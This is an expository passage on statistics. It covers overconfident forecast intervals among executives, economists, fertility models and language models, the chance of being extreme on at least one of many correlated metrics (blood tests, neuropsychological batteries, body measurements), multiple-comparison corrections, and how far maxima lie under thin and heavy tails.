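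The interval widths are better evidence because they don't depend on the market's returns in one particular decade. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80 percent of past one-year returns spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4 percent of the executives gave an interval wider than 42.2 points.

The figures from Boutros and colleagues suggest that narrowness alone could explain the misses. Over their longer period, the executives' average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent, which rules out general optimism or pessimism. Annual returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, and the average interval was 14.3 points wide. If returns are normal, a perfectly centred interval of that width contains them about 32 percent of the time, close to the actual coverage of 31.5 percent.

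Experience helped little. In the surveys added after the original study, coverage was 24 percent. After a miss, executives widened their next interval by about 2 points on average, from a starting width of 12.3 points. At that rate it would take 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points implied by market history, but the adjustments shrank with each miss and had disappeared by the ninth. The executives whose first intervals were the worst also adjusted the least. Boutros and colleagues show that a Bayesian who started out far too sure that the market varies little would behave this way, because each surprise would count for little against the initial belief.

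The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) describes a study of 16,559 forecasts that professional economists made for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. On average, the forecasters put their chance of being right at 53 percent but were right 23 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were right two times in three.

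The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, compared the uncertainty stated by forecasters in the same survey with the size of their errors. The two matched on average for forecasts up to about a year ahead. For longer forecasts, the forecasters were too confident, according to Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024). These figures pool all the forecasts, so the averages can match even when some forecasters are much too sure and others much too cautious. Horizon also seems to matter a great deal, so a good record on next quarter's inflation is weak evidence that a forecaster's stated uncertainty will be reliable two years ahead.

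### Good averages and poor coverage in groups

A statistical model has an advantage over these forecasters because it can set the width of its intervals from past errors. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) tested models of this kind on the total fertility rate, the number of births per woman. The study made forecasts for 144 countries and territories from 1995, 2000 and 2006, using only data available at the time, and compared them with the actual rates over the following fifteen years. The average coverage of the 80 and 95 percent intervals was close to the stated level for three of the models, a small neural network, a regression, and BayesTFR, the model behind the United Nations' projections.

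The neural network's 95 percent intervals contained every observation in 57 percent of the populations, but fewer than 80 percent of the observations in about nine populations (6 percent).

Chance could account for some of those nine. Each population has at most 45 yearly observations, and fertility changes slowly, so once it leaves a forecast's interval it tends to stay outside. If this happens after the fifth year in one of a country's three forecasts, it adds ten misses and lowers coverage to 78 percent, even when the other two forecasts are perfect. Forecasts for neighbouring countries also tend to be wrong together. In 2006 all three models predicted that fertility would rise in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, and it fell in all four.

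Stronger evidence comes from groups that a user could have identified in advance. Among populations that began with between 1.5 and 2.1 births per woman, 19.6 percent of observations fell below BayesTFR's 80 percent intervals, when 10 percent should have. Over the last five years of the forecasts, coverage in this group dropped to about 63 percent. The model forecast too many births because it assumes that low fertility will settle or recover towards a long-run level. This is a failure of conditional coverage, meaning coverage within a chosen subgroup. Someone planning schools in such a country would be relying on intervals that missed much more often than the model's overall record suggests.

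The regression shows how easily a single overall score can hide such a failure. An early version estimated each forecast year separately, and Ciganda and colleagues then added a step that smoothed the estimates across years. The smoothing reduced overall error on validation data by only about 0.6 percent. But among the populations with the lowest fertility, it raised coverage of the 80 percent intervals in the last five years from 61.8 to 79.6 percent.

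### Language models

Language models can give an interval for almost any quantity, with no statistical model fitted to its history. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven of them on 1,000 numerical questions, such as how large the world's silver shortfall would be in 2025. Software generated the questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models had no training data from that period, but they could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90 percent interval.

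None of the models reached 90 percent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4 and GPT-5.4 with 75.3. DeepSeek v3.2 was last with 61.5. The best model missed about twice as often as it should have, and the worst nearly four times as often. Over 1,000 independent questions, a calibrated model's coverage would typically vary by only about one percentage point.

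Some questions written by software are bound to have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer on file, causing misses that aren't the forecaster's fault. For such flaws to pull a calibrated model down to 79.1 percent, they would have to make every interval miss on about 12 percent of the questions. That share is high but not absurd, since Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9 percent) in its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. Flawed questions could therefore explain a good part of the best model's shortfall, but not why other models did so much worse on the same questions.

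Coverage also depended on the instructions. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for an interval without naming a level, the coverage of GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3 to 68.2 percent and that of Claude Opus 4.6 from 73.6 to 67.0. Longer reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65 to 73 percent but had no consistent effect on GPT-5.1. Across three models tested at nominal levels of 80, 90 and 95 percent, coverage fell further below the nominal level as that level rose. We should therefore expect a larger shortfall at 98 percent, which the benchmark did not include.

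Coverage was also lower for very large answers. Most models reached more than 80 percent when the true value was between 1 and 10, but fell below 65 percent when it was over 100,000. Some of that drop may come from grouping the questions by their true values, which lowers coverage among the largest values even for a calibrated forecaster. The models tended to give wider intervals when their estimates were further off, as people do, but did not widen them enough.

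A much lower figure comes from *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote, 2026), which used a different study design. Eight models were asked to predict how well certain algorithms for inferring cause and effect from data would perform on given datasets. Their predicted ranges contained the true average performance only 15.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.5 percent for ranges drawn at random.

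That is poor forecasting, but it isn't a test of calibration, because nobody had told the models what percentage their ranges should contain. Venkatesh and colleagues also point out that the ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the confidence intervals for the true averages. This doesn't show that the ranges were generous, because the confidence intervals came from 100 runs of each algorithm and would have shrunk with more runs, whereas the models' uncertainty didn't depend on the number of runs.

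### Comparing the records

These records use different nominal levels, so their miss rates are hard to compare directly. A 21 percent miss rate is slightly above the 20 percent expected of 80 percent intervals, but far above the 2 percent expected of 98 percent intervals. As with the Harvard students, the table therefore gives the factor by which each set of intervals would have to be widened to reach its stated level, assuming normally distributed errors and correctly centred intervals.

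| Forecasters | Stated level | Observed coverage | Width needed, relative to width given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard students, untrained | 98% | 54% | 3.1 |
| Harvard students, two groups after training | 98% | 77% | 1.9 |
| People who gave probabilities for supplied values | 98% | 95% | 1.2 |
| Weather forecasters, next day's high, larger experiment | 75% | 79% | 0.9 |
| Finance executives, 2001 to 2011 | 80% | 36.3% | 2.7 |
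| BayesTFR, fertility of 1.5 to 2.1, years 11 to 15 | 80% | 63% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 90% | 61.5% | 1.9 |

By this measure, the finance executives were almost as overprecise as the untrained students, although the executives missed about three times as often as they should have and the students 23 times as often. The students' multiple is so much larger mainly because a 98 percent interval should miss only 2 percent of the time.

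The language models did better than either group, but they answered different questions and could look things up, so the table doesn't show that they are better calibrated than people in general. The last column is only a rough guide. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the intervals would need to be even wider, especially at 98 percent.

### Growth that may stop

In QuantSightBench, newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, which suggests that the problem might shrink as models improve. However, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models did worse at forecasting quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing, such as the number of cases in an epidemic.

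Merrill and colleagues' cleanest experiment used 50 simulated epidemics. Each model saw 60 steps of accelerating growth as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In every epidemic, a public-health measure later made cases peak and decline. The models gave five percentiles from the 10th to the 90th, and the researchers scored the whole forecast with the continuous ranked probability score. This score adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold, so a forecast far from the outcome scores worse than a close one.

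They then compared the models' scores with a general index of their ability. The rank correlation was −0.62, on a scale from −1, where the more capable model always forecasts worse, to 1, where it always forecasts better. When they replaced the accelerating growth with steady growth and kept a similar sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61. A sudden drop therefore puts the more capable models at a disadvantage only when it follows accelerating growth.

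The same pattern appeared in real data. Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, which they had not selected for dramatic reversals. More capable models did better at two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64) and worse at twenty weeks (−0.41). The twenty-week correlation comes from 29 models and has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.69 to −0.03, so the effect could be slight. The pattern was stronger for American house prices before the crash and for episodes of hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those cases knowing the trend would break. It did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively.

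The more capable models moved their 90th percentile up to follow the growth and left their 10th percentile roughly where it was, which made their 80 percent intervals wider rather than narrower. That change can't by itself cause more misses, but it makes the forecasts less precise, because the upper end lies far above the outcome when growth stops. In the worst measles seasons, the higher upper end was closer to the truth. Merrill and colleagues report scores and not coverage, so their results show that these models' forecasts got worse, but not that their intervals missed more often.

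In some cases the whole forecast was too high. Claude Opus 4.6, given figures from Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecast was about seven million times the eventual value. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 cases and reduced it for house prices and measles, but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crisis when asked.

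### Reports of too little confidence

A few reports describe underconfidence instead. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached a sound conclusion and then put too little confidence in it. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The model used the primary to estimate a turnout of 1.34 million, but it called the method unstable and gave a probability of 25 percent. More than 2 million people voted.

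The examples come from a review of the model's 130 worst forecasts, and any forecaster's worst forecasts will include low probabilities for events that happened. To show that the model was underconfident, FutureSearch would need to check, across all its forecasts, whether events it gave low probabilities happened more often than it forecast. One of the examples doesn't clearly show underconfidence, because the model gave an 85 percent chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8 percent of its value by the end of the year, and the peso lost about 5 percent.

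The turnout forecast also implies an interval, because a 25 percent chance of more than 1.3 million votes means a 75 percent chance of 1.3 million or fewer. The model discounted its own calculation, but its turnout forecast was still too confident, and the result fell far outside the range it rated most likely. A forecaster who habitually expects little change can seem cautious on yes-or-no questions and still give intervals that are too narrow.

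## The chance of being extreme on at least one of many metrics

A forecaster who gives fifty 98 percent intervals should expect one miss, even if all fifty are for measurements of the same man, such as his height, resting pulse, grip strength and blood sodium. Even if he is ordinary overall, he will on average fall outside one of the ranges. Someone who hears only about that metric may think he is extraordinary, or that the figure must be a mistake.

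### Independent metrics

A person has a 98 percent chance of falling inside the central range on one metric. If the metrics are independent, so that a person's value on one gives no information about the others, we can multiply the chances. The probability of falling inside the range on all k metrics is 0.98^k, and the probability of being extreme on at least one is

1 − 0.98^k.

The expected number of extreme metrics is 0.02k. The number for any one person follows the binomial distribution, like the number of misses in a record of independent forecasts.

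| Metrics examined | Expected number of extremes | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 33% | 6.0% |
| 35 | 0.7 | 51% | 15% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 26% |
| 100 | 2 | 87% | 60% |

With 35 independent metrics, a person is slightly more likely than not to be extreme on at least one. With 100, only about 1.1 billion of the world's 8 billion people would be extreme on none of them.

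These figures depend heavily on the cut-off. Normand and Peleg (2018), in *Probability of Being Strange According to Paulos*, illustrate a version by the mathematician John Allen Paulos, who counts a person as strange on a trait if they are in the top or bottom 5 percent. That makes 10 percent of people strange on each trait, so only 0.5 percent would be normal on all of 50 independent traits. If the normal range for each trait covered 98 percent of people instead of 90 percent, 36 percent would be normal on all 50. If the cut-offs differ between independent metrics, the chance of being extreme on at least one is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the share of people who are extreme on that metric.

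Paulos's conclusion that most people are probably strange also depends on the traits being independent, and it would be hard to list 50 independent human traits. Tall men, for example, tend to have long arms, large feet and high body weights.

### How much dependence can change the answer

The expected number of extremes per person is 0.02k whether or not the metrics are related, because averages add up either way. Dependence changes only how the extremes are distributed among people. With 20 metrics, there are on average 40 extremes per 100 people. If the same people are extreme on every metric, two people have all 40, and the chance of being extreme on at least one metric is 2 percent. If nobody is extreme on more than one metric, 40 people have one each, and the chance is 40 percent. In general, the chance is between 2 percent and 2k percent, with an upper limit of 100 percent for 50 or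 more metrics.

Shalizi (2024), in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, points out that both ends of this range require a lot of dependence. If the metrics are independent, the chance is close to the upper end, because two rare events seldom happen to the same person. For 10 independent metrics it is 18.3 percent, and the maximum is 20 percent. Dependence can therefore lower the chance a great deal, but it can't raise it much unless there are many metrics.

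For many physical measurements, correlation between metrics cannot raise the chance of being extreme on at least one. Metrics are jointly normal if every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. Zbyněk Šidák proved in 1967 that if metrics are jointly normal and each range is centred on the mean, the chance of falling inside all the ranges is at least the product of the separate chances. So with k metrics and a 98% chance of falling inside each range, the chance of falling outside at least one is at most 1 − 0.98^k, the figure for independent metrics. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Equality Cases of the Weak Simplex Conjecture* that the chance is strictly lower than this if any two of the metrics are correlated.

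Their proof for two metrics is easy to follow. The further a person's value on the first metric is from the mean, in either direction, the less likely their value on the second is to fall inside its range. People inside the range on the first metric are closer to the mean than people outside it, so they have a better than average chance of being inside on the second. A negative correlation has the same effect as a positive one, because the ranges extend equally far on both sides of the mean. For more than two metrics, Su and colleagues use a deeper theorem about normal distributions that Thomas Royen proved in 2014.

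The share of people who are extreme on at least one metric can exceed the figure for independent metrics if only high values count as extreme. If one metric is the negative of another, no one is in the top 2 percent on both, so 4 percent of people are in the top 2 percent on one or the other, compared with 3.96 percent under independence. The excess can be larger when the metrics are not normally distributed. If 20 occupations each employ 2 percent of adults, and no one has more than one job, then 40 percent of adults are in the top 2 percent for hours worked in one of the 20, compared with 33 percent under independence.

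### Twenty correlated metrics

A one-factor model shows how far correlation can lower the chance. Each person has a common factor, such as overall body size, that affects every metric equally, and each metric also has its own independent variation. If r is the correlation between any two metrics, a person's standardized value on each metric is

√r × (common factor) + √(1 − r) × (own variation),

where both parts are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Dey and Bhandari (2021), in *FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal*, use this model for one-sided cut-offs, and it works in the same way for two-sided ones.

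Once we fix the common factor, the metrics are independent, so we can find the chance of at least one extreme with the ordinary formula. We then average that chance over the possible values of the common factor. Suppose the correlation is 0.5. For a person with an average common factor, each metric has a 0.1 percent chance of being extreme, and the chance of at least one extreme among 20 metrics is 2 percent. For a person whose common factor is two standard deviations from the mean, those chances are 9.9 percent and 87 percent. The chance of at least one extreme, averaged over everyone, is 21 percent.

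| Correlation between any two of 20 metrics | Extreme on at least one | Extreme on at least two | Average number of extremes among people with any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6.0% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 7.1% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 8.1% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 6.3% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 20 |

Weak correlations between metrics hardly change a person's chance of being extreme on at least one. Even at a correlation of 0.5, which is strong for most human traits, that chance is 20 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single metric.

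Correlation raises the chance of several extremes, even though it lowers the chance of at least one. A man's large size, for example, can make his arms, legs and feet all extremely long. The chance that a person is extreme on three or more of the 20 metrics is 0.7 percent if the metrics are independent and 4.2 percent if their correlation is 0.5. Šidák's ceiling applies only to the chance of at least one extreme, so using the independent formula for three or more would make the correlated case seem six times as rare as it is.

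### Blood tests

Medical laboratories print a reference range beside each blood test result, and the range is normally meant to contain the central 95 percent of results from healthy people. One healthy person in 20 therefore falls outside it on any given test. If a doctor orders 20 independent tests, 64 percent of healthy patients (1 − 0.95^20) will have at least one result outside its range.

Jørgensen and Lind (2022), in *Blood tests*, show how easily this happens. General practitioners in the Danish capital region can order a set of tests with a few clicks. The set for suspected dementia contains 25 tests and gives a healthy patient up to a 72 percent chance of at least one abnormal result. The largest set, for patients with vague symptoms that might indicate a serious disease, contains 40 tests and gives up to an 87 percent chance. Jørgensen and Lind say "up to" because the tests are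 correlated. They worry that abnormal results in healthy patients lead to unnecessary further tests and treatment.

Mold, Aspy and colleagues (1998), in *The Determination and Interpretation of Reference Intervals for Multichannel Serum Chemistry Tests*, analysed 20 blood tests from a large screening programme in Oklahoma for members of a state health insurance plan. At least one result was outside the laboratory's range for 4,498 people and none was for 4,260, so 51 percent had an abnormal result, compared with the theoretical 64 percent. Not all the participants were healthy, which should have pushed the figure above 64 percent.

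Much of the difference arose because the laboratory's ranges were too wide. Only 4.0 percent of results fell outside them, when 5 percent should have. For example, the range for albumin, a blood protein, started at 3.0 grams per decilitre, although 97.5 percent of the participants had at least 3.7. If 20 independent tests each flagged 4 percent of people, 56 percent of people would have at least one abnormal result. The wide ranges therefore account for about 8 percentage points of the shortfall, and dependence between tests accounts for the other 5 or so.

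Mold and colleagues also calculated new ranges from 270 especially healthy participants. Of the people with an abnormal result by the laboratory's ranges, 54 percent had no abnormal results by the new ranges. Of those with no abnormal result by the laboratory's ranges, 33 percent now had at least one. Who counted as abnormal therefore depended at least as much on the choice of reference group as on the number of tests. None of the five laboratories that Mold and colleagues contacted followed all the published recommendations for setting ranges, and one used limits from a manufacturer that had tested 200 blood donors in New York.

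Patients who see a doctor have more abnormal results than chance would produce. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* reports that 64 percent of 1,163 Dutch primary care patients had at least one abnormal result, from an average of 9.9 tests each. Twenty independent tests would also flag 64 percent of healthy people, but the match is a coincidence. Ten would flag 40 percent, so the other 24 percentage points in the study must come mostly from illness or from badly set ranges. A single abnormal result is still weak evidence of illness, because so many healthy people would have one too.

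### Memory and reasoning tests

Psychologists face the same problem when they look for brain damage with a battery of tests of memory, attention and reasoning. In 2007, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gault published a method for handling correlated tests. The program on Crawford's page, *Estimating percentage of population exhibiting abnormally low scores and score differences*, uses the correlations between the tests to simulate the scores of a large number of people, then counts how many have one low score, two low scores and so on.

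They applied it to the four main scores of a standard adult intelligence test, counting a score as low if it fell in the bottom 5 percent. If the scores were independent, 18.5 percent of people would have at least one low score and 1.4 percent would have two or more. In the simulation, the figures were 13.2 percent and 4.6 percent. As in the one-factor model, correlation lowered the share of people with at least one low score and raised the share with two or more.

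Results from real people look similar. Heaton and colleagues reported in 2004 that 28 percent of 1,189 neurologically normal adults had at least one score more than two standard deviations below the mean among their 25 test scores. A normal distribution has 2.3 percent of people below that point, so independent scores would have given 44 percent. Even at the lower rate, a clinician who treats one such score in 25 as a sign of brain damage would be wrong about more than a quarter of healthy people. Binder, Iverson and Brooks also warned clinicians in 2009 that low scores are common among healthy adults.

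Some of the correlation between such tests comes from age and education, which affect most of them at once. Among 327 reasonably healthy adults from Baltimore and Hartford, the average correlation between measures was 0.35. It fell to 0.16 when researchers compared each person with people of similar age, education, sex, race and estimated earlier intelligence. This adjustment stopped abnormal scores from being concentrated among older and less educated people, but it didn't reduce the total number of abnormal scores, because every group has its own bottom 2 percent.

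### The missing average man

The best-known demonstration with many metrics looks at people near the average rather than at the extremes. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) examined the measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel, often described as pilots. He chose ten dimensions useful for designing clothes, and called a man approximately average on a dimension if his measurement was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. On most dimensions, roughly a quarter to a third of the men were approximately average.

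He then went through the dimensions one at a time, removing the men who were not approximately average. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 remained after height, 302 after chest circumference, and 143 after sleeve length. The number fell to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2 over the next six dimensions, and nobody was left after the tenth.

*Are You Normal?*, from Probably Overthinking It, repeats the elimination with 4,086 men the US Army measured in 2010 and 2011. The last three steps left 3, 2 and 0 men, as in 1952. None of the 1,986 women passed all ten tests either, even with a wider band of 0.4 standard deviations.

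The result is less surprising than it sounds. If the ten dimensions had been independent, multiplying the shares of men who were approximately average on each would give an expected 0.01 men passing all ten. The dimensions were correlated, which made near-average men much more common. Two men passed the first nine tests, when independence predicts 0.05. Even so, none of the 4,063 men passed all ten.

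Daniels's finding is a good reason not to design a uniform or a cockpit for the average man, but it doesn't show that everyone is extreme. Most of the men who failed were only a little taller or thinner than average. If we instead use ranges that each contain 98 percent of the men, at most 20 percent can be extreme on at least one of the same ten dimensions, however the dimensions depend on one another, so at least 3,250 of the 4,063 would be inside all ten ranges.

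### Stricter cut-offs and their cost

Someone who examines 20 metrics may want at most a 2 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction gives each metric a cut-off of 0.1 percent. This works however the metrics depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false alarm can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Šidák's correction sets the cut-off p by solving 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.02, which gives 0.101 percent. The overall chance is then exactly 2 percent for independent metrics, and at most 2 percent for jointly normal ones with two-sided cut-offs, but the gain over Bonferroni is too small to matter.

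For a normal distribution, a 0.1 percent cut-off lies 3.29 standard deviations from the mean instead of 2.33. For the men's heights, the range of 159 to 191 centimetres widens to 152 to 198.

With the correction, we miss more of the cases we are looking for. Suppose an illness raises one blood value by three standard deviations. The ordinary 98 percent range would flag 75 percent of the patients who have it, while the corrected range would flag only 39 percent. Shalizi notes that any correction of this kind reduces false alarms but misses more cases, so its value depends on which mistake is worse. A doctor who can repeat a cheap test may well prefer the false alarms.

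Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when metrics are correlated. Dey and Bhandari prove that if all pairs of normally distributed metrics have the same positive correlation, Bonferroni's overall false-alarm rate approaches zero as the number of metrics grows. In their simulations with one-sided cut-offs, a correlation of 0.5 and a target rate of 5 percent, the actual rate was 0.8 percent with 10,000 metrics and 0.06 percent with 100 million.

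For 20 metrics, this waste is small. At a correlation of 0.5, the Bonferroni cut-offs give an overall rate of about 1.5 percent instead of 2. The exact cut-off, calculated from the one-factor model, would be about 3.21 standard deviations rather than 3.29.

A different remedy judges all the metrics together. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two blood tests with 95 percent ranges. Used separately, the ranges flagged about 9.5 percent of healthy people when the correlation between the tests was 0.3, and 7.8 percent when it was 0.8. They then used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pair of results is from the average pair after allowing for the correlation. For two results x and y, in standard deviations from their means, with correlation r, its square is

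(x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

Flagging people for whom this exceeds 5.99 gave a false-alarm rate of 5 percent at every correlation.

The two methods can give different results for the same patient, and the joint method is better at finding unusual combinations of scores. If the correlation is 0.8, a patient who is two standard deviations above the mean on both tests is outside both ranges, but the squared distance is only 4.4, because people who are high on one test are usually high on the other. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one test and 1.5 below on the other is inside both ranges but has a squared distance of 22.5.

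Mahalanobis distance is worse than a Bonferroni correction at finding a single extreme value among many ordinary ones. With 20 uncorrelated metrics, the squared distance averages 20, and the cut-off for the most unusual 2 percent of people is 35. To reach that cut-off, a person with typical values on 19 of the metrics would have to be about four standard deviations from the mean on the last one, compared with 3.29 under Bonferroni. A large Mahalanobis distance also doesn't show which test the doctor should investigate.

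When there are thousands of metrics, trying to avoid every false alarm may be the wrong aim. Shalizi's example is a brain scan that tests about 16,000 small regions for activity. At a 2 percent error rate, about 320 regions would appear active by chance, but a researcher could probably tolerate one or two false alarms. Benjamini and Hochberg's method, published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged metrics.

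The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with a p-value for each metric, which is the chance that an ordinary case would lie at least as far out as the one observed. The researcher sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/k of the permitted share of false findings, the second with 2/k, and so on. Every metric up to the last one at or below its limit counts as a finding.

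Suppose there are 20 metrics and the permitted share is 5 percent. The four smallest p-values are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 percent, and the rest are above 5 percent. The limits for those four are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 percent, so the method flags all four. Bonferroni at 5 percent would apply the 0.25 percent limit to every metric and flag only the first. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumes that the metrics with nothing unusual about them are independent. The method also allows some false alarms, so it suits a search for leads better than a decision about one patient.

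### Which metrics to count

All these corrections need a value for k, and the right number is often smaller than the number of metrics measured. Suppose a doctor orders a potassium test because a patient takes a drug that can lower potassium, and the laboratory's machine also reports 19 other results. Because the doctor chose potassium in advance, the other results don't change a healthy patient's 2 percent chance of being extreme on it. Correcting for 20 metrics would only make the doctor more likely to miss a dangerous potassium level.

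The doctor can still look at the other results if they are treated as a separate search. For example, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 2 percent, the doctor could allow 1 percent for potassium and divide the other 1 percent among the remaining 19 tests. The cut-off would then be 2.58 standard deviations for potassium and about 3.47 for each of the others.

If the observer chooses the metric after looking, k includes every metric he would have mentioned had it been extreme. Suppose he notices that a man has very long forearms, looks up the figures and finds that the man is in the top 1 percent. He would have been just as impressed by a short neck or wide hips, so k includes those too. The Army survey has 94 measurements for each person, so on average a person is in the top or bottom 1 percent on 1.9 of them. If the measurements were all independent, 85 percent of people would be that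 extreme on at least one.

Comparisons between metrics add more ways to be extreme. Twenty metrics form 190 pairs, and an observer might notice that a man's arms are long for his legs even if neither length is unusual by itself. Crawford's program counts large differences between pairs of test scores as well as low scores, because psychologists look at both.

The observer can also move the cut-off. A man at the 98.5th percentile is inside the central 98 percent range, but he is also in the top 2 percent. If the observer counts anyone in the top 2 percent or the bottom 2 percent as extreme, 4 percent of people will qualify on each metric, instead of the 2 percent who are outside the central range.

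We usually don't know exactly how many metrics the observer would have considered, but we can calculate how many would make the case unremarkable. If only one person in 10,000 has a value that extreme on a given metric, searching through 100 metrics would turn up something as rare for at most 1 percent of people, and searching through 1,000 would do so for at most 10 percent. With 35 independent metrics, a person is more likely than not to fall in the outer 2 percent on at least one. If the observer also picked the man out of a crowd, the size of the crowd matters too.

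The cleanest way to check an extreme result found among many metrics is to collect new data. Suppose an official checks a town's rates of 50 diseases and finds that one was unusually high last year. The official can name that disease now and check only its rate next year. If last year's high rate was due to chance, and the years are independent, the new rate has only a 2 percent chance of being extreme.

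## How far the most extreme members should lie, with thin and heavy tails

Picking the tallest man out of a crowd means comparing everyone in it, so we should expect the man picked to be taller than one chosen at random. How much taller depends on the size of the crowd and on the tail of the distribution, the part far from its centre. In a thin tail, such as the normal curve's, large values become rare at least exponentially fast, and even the most extreme member is fairly close to the rest. In a heavy tail they become rare more slowly, and one member can lie far beyond all the others without any error.

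### The largest of many values

Let F(x) be the share of a population at or below x. The largest of n independent values is at or below x only if all n values are, and the probability of that is

F(x)^n.

In the example of men's heights, with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, 99.982 percent of men are shorter than 200 centimetres. The chance that nobody in a group of 1,000 reaches 200 is 0.99982^1000, or 84 percent. In a group of a million, it is practically zero. The chance of being inside the range on all of k metrics, 0.98^k, comes from the same multiplication.

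In a population of n, a convenient estimate of the typical maximum is the value that one member in n exceeds. For 1,000 men it is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or 197 centimetres, and for a million it is 4.8, or 208 centimetres. The tallest man exceeds this value 63 percent of the time, so the average maximum is slightly higher, at 3.2 and 4.9 standard deviations. The average maximum grows very slowly with population size. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives only 6.45 standard deviations for ten billion values.

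The best-known heavy tail is the power law. If m is the minimum and a is the tail exponent, the share of members above x is

(m / x)^a.

In a power-law distribution with minimum m and exponent a, the share of members above x is (m/x)^a. If the exponent is 2, doubling x cuts that share to a quarter, however large x already is. The largest of n members typically lies near the value where the share is 1/n, which is m × n^(1/a). With an exponent of 2, that is about 32 times the minimum among 1,000 members and 1,000 times the minimum among a million.

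The Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is bell-shaped but behaves like a power law with exponent 3 far from its centre. The table gives its typical maximum when scaled to the same standard deviation as the normal curve.

| Members | Normal, in standard deviations | Student-t, in standard deviations | Power law with exponent 2, in multiples of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 10 |
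| 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 32 |
| 1 million | 4.8 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 6.3 | 1,200 | 89,000 |

In a group of 100, the normal and Student-t curves are hard to tell apart. But if heights had the Student-t distribution, the tallest of a million men would be nearly 6 metres, so we can rule that distribution out. The normal curve isn't right for the tallest people either. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 centimetres tall, nearly 14 standard deviations above the mean in this example. He had a rare growth disorder, which a curve fitted to ordinary men doesn't account for.

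The maximum is also much less predictable when the tail is heavy. Half the time, the tallest of 1,000 men will be between 196 and 199 centimetres. For 1,000 values from the power law with exponent 2, the equivalent range is 27 to 59 times the minimum, and one time in 20 the largest value is more than 140 times the minimum. These rare large values raise the average maximum to 56 times the minimum, according to a formula in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*.

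In heavy-tailed data, a large gap between the largest value and the second largest is weak evidence of an error. With an exponent of 2, there is a one-in-four chance that the largest value is more than twice the second largest, however many members there are. Heights have thin tails, so the tallest of 1,000 men is on average only about 2 centimetres taller than the second tallest.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives figures for the populations of 19,447 American cities, towns and villages in the 2000 census. The mean was about 9,000 and the standard deviation about 78,000, so New York, with 8 million people, was 103 standard deviations above the mean. If the populations were normally distributed, the largest of the 19,447 would typically be 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, at about 310,000 people. Someone who knew only the mean and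 standard deviation might well suspect that New York's figure was a typing error.

Clauset and colleagues fitted a power law with a tail exponent of 1.37 to the 580 places with more than about 52,000 people. (They quote the exponent of the density, which is larger by 1.) The typical maximum is then 52,000 × 580^(1/1.37), or about 5.5 million. The chance that at least one city has 8 million or more is about 45 percent, so New York's size is not suspicious under this model.

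### Records and return periods

Extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave when n is large. Its central theorem is that the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, can converge to only three families (Taleb, 2020, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*). The Gumbel family fits maxima from normal and exponential distributions, the Fréchet family fits those from power laws, and the Weibull family fits those of quantities with a fixed upper limit, such as exam marks. Maxima from a normal distribution approach the Gumbel limit so slowly that Taleb recommends calculating F(x)^n directly.

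Engineers often express rarity as a return period, which is 1 divided by the yearly probability. A flood level that a river has a 1 percent chance of exceeding each year has a return period of 100 years. The name misleads people who think it means exactly one such flood every 100 years. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood is 26 percent in 30 years and 63 percent in 100.

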